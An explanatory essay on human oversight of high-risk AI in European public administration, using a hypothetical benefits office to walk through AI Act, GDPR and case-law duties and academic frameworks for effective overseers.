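# Human oversight of high-risk AI in public administration, and whether it can be delegated to a competent authority

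## High-risk AI in public bodies and the two kinds of oversight

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system in use, interpret its outputs, and override or stop it when they see reason to. In public administration, a benefits office, police force, immigration service or court might use such a system, and its outputs can affect whether someone keeps their income, home or liberty. The main European law on the subject is the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Union published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. It requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for most of the systems that concern public bodies, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

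### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring. High-risk systems come next, then systems with limited risk, then those with little or none. The Act permits high-risk systems, though another law may forbid a particular use. The organisations that build and use these systems have extra duties, because a mistake could seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

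For public bodies, the important route into the high-risk class is the AI Act's *Annex III*, a closed list of uses under eight headings. Products with their own safety rules, such as surgical robots, have a separate route. Whether Annex III covers a system depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Working in a sensitive field is not enough. For example, software that draws up police patrol shifts is not high-risk, because no entry describes it.

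Six of the eight headings cover decisions that public authorities take about members of the public: benefits, policing, migration, justice, education and biometrics. The other two are critical infrastructure and employment, which apply to a city if it uses AI to run its waterworks or sift job applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many worked examples to show where the boundaries lie, and the Commission has also put these online by area. The guidelines are a consultation draft, so some of the boundaries may change.

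The European Commission's *Essential Services* describes a system that checks sickness benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud. A case handler then determines whether each flagged claim is fraudulent, but the system is still high-risk because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. In policing, software may combine victim statements, police reports and restraining orders to estimate how much danger a person faces from domestic violence. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* treats this as high-risk because a flawed estimate can leave a victim exposed to further abuse. Forecasts of burglary by neighbourhood are not on the high-risk list as long as they concern places and not identifiable people.

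The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of a system that turns a traveller's personal history, travel patterns and watch-list matches into a risk score. A border guard uses the score to decide whether to send the traveller for a second check. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not one that only transcribes hearings.

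The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classifies systems as high-risk when municipalities use them to automatically assign children to public schools based on home address, catchment area, free places and where their siblings go. Biometric systems recognise people by features such as face, voice or gait. The Commission's *Biometrics* classifies a system that identifies a burglary suspect from a security camera image as high-risk. It does not classify a device that compares a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's own identity card as high-risk, because the device only confirms that the card belongs to the person holding it.

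A supplier can classify a system that fits the list as not high-risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means processing their data automatically to evaluate such things as their finances, reliability or behaviour. Two more of the European Commission's benefits examples show how small the difference between exempt and high-risk systems can be. Software that summarises medical reports is exempt, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

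Adding a human reviewer does not make a system low-risk because, according to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. It can only help to show that the system's own task is minor. Contracting the work out does not make the system low-risk either, because the list of high-risk uses covers private companies acting on a public authority's behalf. A public body that places an official between the system and the citizen has begun to meet its duties, but all of them still apply.

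### One system, from supplier to decision letter

A hypothetical city benefits office handles 20,000 claims a year, or about 80 every working day. It uses an AI system that examines each claim and flags some for suspension of payment. An official then reviews each flagged claim and decides whether to suspend payment.

The software company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, also applies that term to any organisation that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name, so public authorities can be providers too. If the city's own programmers had built the system for the office, the city would have been both provider and user, with the duties of each.

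The benefits office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It chose to buy the system, decides which claims go through it, and organises the work around it. The system is high-risk because it closely resembles the Commission's sickness-benefit example. If the system judges claimants' reliability from their personal data, it also profiles them, and the provider cannot use the exemption for minor tasks.

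When the system flags a claim, the official who opens the file is the operator, the person who works with the system's outputs in individual cases. She sees the flag, reads what the claimant sent in, and decides whether to stop payment. If she stops it, the city sends a letter in its own name, and the claimant may never learn the name of the software company.

(In the AI Act itself, "operator" is a legal umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers and other organisations in the supply chain. Anyone who goes from the benefits office to the statute should expect the word to change its meaning.)

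The overseer is a person the office has assigned to human oversight. This may be the official who operates the system, or a team leader who watches the whole stream of flags. An official who holds both roles has to consider, as operator, whether a particular claimant's payment should stop. As overseer, she also has to notice if the system has started to flag nearly everyone who moved house last month, and she needs the power to act on it. Unlike a deployer, which can be an organisation, an overseer has to be a human being. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's central provision on human oversight, refers to oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for individual people.

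The competent authority is outside this chain and does not handle claims before the decision letters go out. It is a national body that a country designates under the AI Act, and for a benefits office it will usually be the market surveillance authority. That name comes from product safety law, where such authorities look for goods that break the rules. The benefits office is one of many deployers that the authority oversees.

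### Why legislators wanted a person involved

Legislators wanted a person in this chain for several reasons, most plainly to catch errors. Other rules for high-risk systems are meant to make them accurate and safe before anyone uses them. According to the European Commission's text of the provision, human oversight addresses in particular the risks that remain, so legislators assumed that some mistakes would get through. In the benefits office, the system might flag a claim because of earnings that belong to someone with a similar name, and an official who opens the file has a chance to notice. Where a mistake could do great damage, the law calls for more than one person to check. *Recital 73*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, cites the consequences of a wrong biometric match and says that two people should normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

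Another reason is that the data can leave out relevant circumstances. A claimant may have missed a deadline because she was in hospital, but the system's data show only that she missed it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary in the Polish legal publication In Principle, traces this idea to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The guidelines start from respect for human autonomy. On the commentary's reading, a machine may outperform people at a task, but only people can understand the wider setting and see what might go wrong in it.

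Legislators also wanted someone to remain answerable. The European Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result, so it can be hard to tell whether the system has treated someone unfairly, for example in an application for a public benefit. If an official relied on the system's score, the claimant can ask that official for reasons and challenge the answer. *Recital 61* of the AI Act states that AI tools may support a judge, but that a human must make the final decision.

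Critics of AI regulation object that people cannot properly oversee a machine that exceeds their own abilities. In Principle takes this objection seriously, but replies that European lawmakers chose to give humans the last word anyway, as a matter of values. That reply justifies oversight better as a way to assign responsibility than as a way to catch errors. A legislature can decide who must answer for a decision, but whether an official notices a wrong flag depends on what she can see, how much time she has and how she responds to a machine's advice. If she signs for a decision she had no real means of checking, the office has someone to hold answerable, but a claimant may still lose a payment by mistake.

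### Oversight inside the body, supervision from outside

The word "oversight" is used for two different jobs, and much of the confusion in this field comes from that. A nurse oversees an infusion pump and a regulator oversees the hospital, but their work has little in common. The term "human oversight" is best reserved for the work of people inside the deploying body who can change an output or stop the system. When an outside public authority checks that body or the provider, this is "supervision".

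If the system wrongly flags a claim, the official can reject the flag the same day, before it affects the claimant's payment. The market surveillance authority may hear of the mistake weeks later, through a complaint or an inspection, or may never hear of it, so a claimant who needs the money that month depends on the official. The authority checks whether the system and the organisations behind it comply with the law. It acts on the organisations and the product, for instance by ordering a provider to withdraw a dangerous system from the market.

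The overseers and the authority also differ in their independence from the office. The office chooses and trains its overseers and can move them to other work, but it does not choose the authority, which must be able to conclude that the office has done its job badly.

*In Principle* describes the Act as putting human oversight into practice at several levels, through the duties of providers, the duties of deployers, and the rights and duties of supervisory authorities. This is a reasonable summary of the whole law, but a busy manager reading it could confuse the two kinds of oversight and conclude that a public body can obtain its human oversight from a national authority.

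The manager of the benefits office learns that competent and trained people must oversee the flagging system, but she has few such people. She also learns that the state has set up an authority, with experts on its staff, to oversee AI. She therefore considers delegation, which means entrusting a task to another person or body. The authority's existing work does not include reviewing the flags before the letters go out. For the proposal to work, the authority would have to take on a new job and review the city's claims, or watch the city's system, day by day.

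The manager's question is still reasonable once the two meanings are separated. The AI Act's preamble allows the people who confirm a biometric match to come from "one or more entities", so the legislators did not assume that everyone who helps with human oversight must work for the deployer. The remaining question is whether a competent authority in particular may do the deployer's work. It also matters who is responsible for the result, since the city can hand a task to another body and still be legally responsible for the decision letter.

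## What the law requires of a public body

The AI Act's earliest duties on human oversight fall on the provider. They affect the benefits office while it is still choosing a system, because an official can reject a flag only if the software lets her. The office's own duties begin when it prepares to use the system and continue after it sends out decisions. Data protection law also applies and is sometimes stricter. It can require a person to make the decision where the Act requires only that a person be able to intervene.

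### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight has to guard against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An obvious example of such misuse is an official treating a flag as proof of fraud.

The European Commission's current text of the article allows two types of measure, and a provider may use either or both. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that will not issue a suspension until the official has entered her reasons. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second official reads the file whenever the claimant has children. The provider must identify both types before it puts the system on the market. The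 office should ask for the list before it signs a contract, since some of the measures may need staff it does not have. The measures must also fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

Whichever type the provider chooses, it must supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults. If the provider tested the flagging system mainly on claimants with a monthly salary, the overseer needs to know this so that she can check flags on people with variable earnings more carefully. To monitor for faults, she also needs figures on all the flags together. If the number of flags doubles in the week after the tax office changes its data format, the new format is a more likely cause than a wave of fraud.

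The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The provider has to help her do so, perhaps with training material or an on-screen reminder, but Article 14 does not require proof that she resists the bias.

The official overseeing the system must also be able to interpret its output correctly. A score of 80 might mean that a claim looks more suspicious than 80% of all claims, or that 80 out of 100 claims with that score turned out to contain an irregularity. An official who confuses the two could suspend payment on very weak grounds.

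The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. After a flood has destroyed people's paperwork, the overseer at the benefits office may stop using the system for claims from the affected district. In another case, the official may reject a flag because the earnings belong to someone else. If the office finds the mistake only after payment has stopped, someone must be able to restore the payment and correct the record, so that the system does not flag the claim again next month for the same reason.

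Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt "in a safe state", through a stop button or a similar procedure. In a benefits system, freezing every open claim would leave people without money. A more sensible safe halt would stop the system from flagging claims while payments continue and officials check claims by hand. The office should settle this with the provider beforehand.

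Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, not merely to be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that an outsider can mostly see procedure, such as whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, and that procedure is a poor sign of real capability. The criticism is fair, because a provider's demonstration of an override button in a sales meeting reveals little about whether a busy official will recognise a wrong flag.

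Article 14 makes the two-person check described in the preamble compulsory for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing their features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Both reviewers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. A police force that matched a face from a station camera would normally need two such people to confirm the match before it stopped the traveller.

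The two-person check has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which authorities are most likely to use such systems. The exception applies only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate, so a police chief who is short of staff cannot make that judgment alone. It removes only the second check, and the rest of Article 14 still applies.

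### Before the office switches the system on

*Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

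The Act does not define these four conditions, so the office has to work out what they mean for its own system. Competence includes knowledge of benefits law as well as of the software, because an official who does not know which income counts cannot tell whether a flag is wrong. Training has to cover the system and its known weaknesses. An official who can accept a flag with one click but needs her manager's signature to reject it has less authority in practice than on paper. Support would include enough time for each file, access to the evidence and a manager who backs her when she halts the system.

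The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and softened Article 4, a general rule on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers must now take measures that support their staff's literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The office can therefore be flexible about general AI courses. However, the amendment did not change Article 26, so the office is still in breach if an overseer lacks the necessary training.

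Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. The article refers to "natural persons" but does not specify who must employ them.

Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU database of high-risk systems. If it is not, they may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. They must also register their own use. If an employer plans to use a high-risk system on its workers, it must first tell them and their representatives. This would apply to the benefits office if the software also rated how well its officials handled their files.

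The office must then carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, a study of how its use of the system could affect people's rights. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. It does not cover critical infrastructure, so a city would not need one for AI that helps to run its waterworks. The assessment has to describe:

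- the process in which the office will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they might suffer;
- how the office will carry out human oversight; and
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

Because human oversight is on this list, the office has to plan it and find the overseers before the first claim goes through the system. It must update the assessment if the facts change, for instance if it starts using the system for housing support too.

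The office must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but the Act does not require the authority's approval before use. Many offices will also need a data protection impact assessment under privacy law, and Article 26 requires them to use the provider's information for it. The 2026 amendment lets the office refer to that document in the rights assessment or copy relevant parts into it. It also requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to supply a questionnaire template that allows this. This reduces paperwork, but a privacy assessment may contain little about harms such as a claimant being unable to pay her rent while the office corrects its mistake.

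### While the system is running

The office must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, send the provider ordinary information about the system's performance. If the office has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when officials follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority.

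A public body must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically injured. If a system has been flagging claimants because of their ethnic origin, the public body should treat this as a serious incident. Police forces do not have to include sensitive operational data in their reports.

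The duty to suspend is important because the first person to notice a pattern of wrong flags may be a busy official working through individual files. She can reject each flag without telling anyone that they have something in common. The office needs a way for her to report the pattern and someone with the power to switch the system off that day. The AI Act's preamble supports this wider view of oversight, describing it as covering the system's impacts over its whole lifecycle.

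Deployers are responsible for the input data as far as they control them. The benefits office designs the claim form, so it must make sure that the answers are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the form has no box for irregular work, the system receives inaccurate information about people who do such work, and officials may have to correct the same error repeatedly.

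The office must keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months will often be too short for a benefits office, since a claimant may appeal late and the appeal may take a year. Without the log, the office may be unable to show what an official saw when she stopped a payment. Data protection law also limits how long the office may keep personal data, so the office should match the period to its appeal deadlines and be able to justify it.

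Under *Article 26*, the office must tell people that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them, even if an official has the final say. The system examines every claim, so the office must inform all 20,000 claimants a year, including those the system never flags. A notice on the claim form could do this. Law enforcement follows the information rules in the EU's data protection directive for police. Some police searches with biometric systems also need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review.

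### When a claimant asks why

If the office stops a payment on the basis of the system's output, the claimant can ask for an explanation under Article 86. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

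A letter stating that "the system identified an irregularity and an official confirmed it" would probably not be enough. A useful letter would explain that the system compared the claimant's declared income with tax records and found a difference of €400 in March, and that the official concluded from the claimant's bank statements that the money was wages. The office can write such a letter only if the official knew why the system flagged the claim and recorded her own reasons.

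EU or national law can restrict the right under Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Article 86 is most useful where the data protection right does not apply, which is often the case when an official has taken the final decision.

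### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

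Article 111 sets a separate timetable for systems already on the market, and it can give a public authority much longer to comply. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market or into service, even if a particular city bought its copy later.

| The flagging system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First placed on the market or put into service from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
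| Already on the market or in service before then, design unchanged | By 2 August 2030, if intended for public authorities |
| Already on the market or in service before then, design significantly changed afterwards | From the change |

On this reading, a city could buy an older model in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply, but the provider might never have designed the product for human oversight. The city would do better to write the five abilities into the contract. It should also ask which updates the provider plans, because a significant design change brings the duties forward. Neither the article nor the preamble defines such a change, so it is unclear whether retraining the system on new claims would count. Under another rule, large EU migration and border databases have until the end of 2030 if the AI in them was on the market or in service before 2 August 2027.

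It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act, covering classification, system requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in another chapter, so on the wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the right exists now, and an office could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. A court may have to decide. The office has little to gain from testing the point, since it should be able to explain its decisions under ordinary administrative law anyway.

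### Guidelines and standards still in draft

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. They had been due on 2 February (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). The Commission extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the same closing date and target in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

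These guidelines help an office determine whether its system is high-risk, but they are not a guide to overseeing it. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission intends to publish further guidelines on the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers, which will matter more to the benefits office than the current draft. The 2026 amendment added Article 26 to what these further guidelines must cover and requires the Commission to pay particular attention to local public authorities.

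Technical standards are meant to supply the detail for providers. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one commissioned by the EU and listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament.

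The human oversight standard has a new number, which has made it harder to find. In January 2026, the working draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The committee has since split it, and the May 2026 draft of Part 1 covers only logging (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which Germany's standards institute opened for comment until 7 October 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

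The contents list of the new draft is more specific than Article 14. It lists separate clauses on testing for automation bias, how quickly people need to react, handling overload, and keeping the two reviewers of a biometric match independent. It also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as three functions, each with its own requirements. An office could already turn these headings into questions for a supplier.

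The standard does not replace the office's own work, however. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the British standards body BSI's entry for *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. This includes a city that builds its own system. A city that buys one can use the standard to judge the product, but the product's conformity does not prove that the city has trained its overseers or given them authority.

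The final version may also have known gaps. In 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up delayed AI drafts. If a draft's public enquiry goes well, they will skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it intends to update as the standards develop. The guideline's December 2025 text still refers to the old, combined draft.

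### When a human decision is human enough

The benefits office cannot wait until 2027 to consider human involvement, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefits has such effects. A separate directive contains a similar rule for the police.

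The GDPR allows solely automated decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and safeguards the person's rights. For a public authority, authorisation by law is usually the only realistic basis. A benefits claimant, for example, has no ordinary contract with the benefits office and can hardly consent freely when it controls her income. If no statute lets software suspend her payments, a person must actually make that decision.

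The EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2018) set out a test for whether a decision is solely automated. For human review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the automated result without any actual influence on it, the decision remains solely automated, even if the official signs it.

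The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers took the lending decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court wanted to avoid a gap in which the agency could disclaim the decision and the lender could not explain the score. It also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so people do not have to object to be protected.

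For the benefits office, the judgment means that a flag might count as the decision if officials suspend payment almost whenever they see one. The parallel is not exact, because *SCHUFA* concerned a private company that sold scores to others, whereas the office uses its flags itself. The Court also did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Careful officials would often agree with an accurate system, so frequent agreement does not prove that officials are rubber-stamping its flags. But if they almost always agree, the office should be ready to show from its files that they examined the evidence.

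An earlier case, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), gives a better idea of what a proper review looks like. In its June 2022 judgment, the Court examined EU rules on checking airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria, and staff must review each match individually before passing it on. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 the reviewers had found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong. Without their review, many innocent passengers would have come to the attention of the police.

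The Court upheld the scheme but interpreted it strictly. States must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and reviewers must check both whether the match is justified and whether the automated process discriminates. They must also keep records so that others can later verify that the processing was lawful. Authorities that receive a match may not act against a passenger on the automated result alone and must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human control, partly because they might make it impossible to tell why a passenger had matched.

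This judgment is based on the passenger-data directive and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, not on Article 22 of the GDPR, so its conditions do not automatically bind a benefits office. They are still the Court's most detailed account of individual human review, and an office that met them would also have a strong case that it complies with the GDPR. To meet them, the office would need written criteria for rejecting a flag and a short record of what the official checked.

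The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new wording in a separate bill. The new wording would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would keep authorisation by law, the condition that matters most to public authorities, and clarify that a solely automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The proposal has no effect unless Parliament and the member states adopt it.

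### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, revised in June 2025, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A federal department completes a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision. This rule is clearer than the AI Act's, though much depends on how honestly the department completes the questionnaire. The directive does not bind provinces or cities.

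In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, after which they were to stop using systems that fell short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, whereas the AI Act does not let the head of a benefits office waive Article 26.

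The United Kingdom has moved further from EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and generally allow it if the organisation informs people, lets them make their case and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A British benefits office could let software suspend a payment and involve an official only after the claimant complains, if it has the legal power to do so and does not rely on sensitive data. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

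## Choosing what the overseer does and when

Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, but it does not specify the overseer's duties at the benefits office. The overseer could check whether flags are correct, listen to claimants, or answer for the decision in court, and these tasks need different skills and amounts of time.

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that EU laws keep placing people in automated processes without making clear what those people should achieve or what standard they should meet. The timing of oversight also differs from law to law. Overseers under the AI Act watch a system while it runs, but under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a person may look at an automated removal only after a user has complained. The office therefore has to decide what the overseer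 should achieve before it can decide when she should step in.

### What the person is for

Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden University, distinguishes three roles for the human. *Human in the loop*, the university's introduction to her 2026 commentary on Article 14, calls them output-oriented, process-oriented and accountability-oriented. In the output role, the official at the benefits office improves the result, for example by noticing that the earnings on a file belong to someone else. In the process role, she makes sure the claimant gets a fair procedure by hearing the claimant's side, considering it and giving reasons, which matters even if the decision stays the same. In the accountability role, she must justify the decision to the claimant, her superiors or a court.

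Fink thinks people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but are better at giving those affected the "ear" to which they are entitled. In a 2025 talk, summarised in Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'* (2025), she traced human involvement to the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. She argued that this right can fill gaps left by narrower laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR. Article 41 binds EU institutions, but national administrative law usually gives claimants similar rights against a city, so the office has reason to hear claimants now, whatever the AI Act's timetable.

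If the office gives its official only a flag and two buttons, it gives her the task that Fink thinks people do badly. It would do better to let the official contact the claimant and wait for an answer. This can also improve the output, because the claimant can provide information that the system lacks, such as the fact that she was in hospital.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list similar aims in *Better together*: correcting error and bias, making someone accountable, and bringing empathy into decisions. Their example of empathy is a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability and offers a different form of assessment. Empathy in this sense goes further than a fair hearing because it changes the result. A benefits official can always listen, but she can make an exception only where benefits law allows one. If the law stops payment after a missed deadline, whatever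 the reason for missing it, the office should not present her involvement as a safeguard against hardship.

Accountability is the easiest role to assign because, on paper, it requires only a signature. Fink warns that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. She also warns public bodies not to relax other safeguards just because a person is present.

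Fink groups the requirements for effective oversight under three markers: the overseer's authority, her understanding of the system, and her working environment. An official who understands the software well and has full power to reject its flags may still fail if her manager treats every rejection as a delay. The markers are useful for a first check, but the office also needs to know the specific ways an overseer can fail.

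### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if she can make a difference (causal power), knows when and how to act (epistemic access), is in control of her own actions (self-control) and wants to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another.

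Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In the benefits office, an official might click "reject" after the payment software has already stopped the money. Even if she is well informed and conscientious, her click only adds a note to the file, and the claimant still cannot pay the rent.

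Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation, though not everything, including the risk, the available actions and their likely effects. Suppose the official sees the words "income mismatch" but cannot open the tax record behind them. She has the power to reject the flag but cannot find out that the record carries another person's date of birth. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14's list of abilities covers interpreting a system's output but does not mention its input, which can be just as important.

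An overseer has self-control if she can choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion has a similar effect. After a long afternoon of correct flags, the benefits official may confirm a wrong one without taking in what is on the screen. Telling her to concentrate will not help much if the job makes concentration impossible.

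An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce risks while giving other interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour. Conflicts of interest are a more ordinary problem. If the benefits office rewards its officials for money saved, one of them may let a doubtful suspension stand even though she has the power, knowledge and concentration to prevent it. The AI Act does little to address this condition because it regulates conduct rather than motives. An office could appoint someone who is competent, trained and properly authorised, and then set a performance target that discourages her from intervening.

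On this account, a person is morally responsible for what she does if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An official who lacks any of these is therefore the wrong person to blame, even if her name is on the letter. Sterz and colleagues do not offer this as a test of legal responsibility. They also point out that accountability can backfire. If an official has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may agree with it to avoid the report. The office can reduce this pressure by requiring short reasons whether she agrees or overrides.

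The conditions do not tell the office how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave that to the context. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead measure effectiveness by results, meaning whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

- handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits;
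- error detection, in which they recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them; and
- synergy, in which they correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, ideally doing better than either people or the system could do alone.

The office can check the four conditions before it switches the system on, but it can measure results only afterwards. Results can also show that an official is making no use of the system. The office would miss this if it looked only at wrongful suspensions, because an official who rejected every flag would prevent all of them.

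### Where in the process a person can step in

An office can have people review every output, review some of them, watch overall patterns, or stop the system. These options catch different errors, so most offices will need a combination.

| Point of intervention | What it can catch | What it misses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | A wrong result in a particular case, before it takes effect | Patterns that no single file reveals | Each output could seriously harm someone, and there is time to examine it |
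| Review of selected outputs | Errors in the chosen cases and, if the choice is random, signs of common faults | Most individual errors outside the selection | Single errors are minor or easy to reverse, or there are too many outputs to read |
| Monitoring of overall patterns | Declining accuracy, sudden jumps, unequal treatment of groups | Isolated errors, and harm done before the pattern is visible | The system handles many similar cases |
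| Power to stop the system | No errors by itself, but it keeps a known fault from spreading | Any fault that nobody has noticed | A fault affects many cases, and staff can work without the system |

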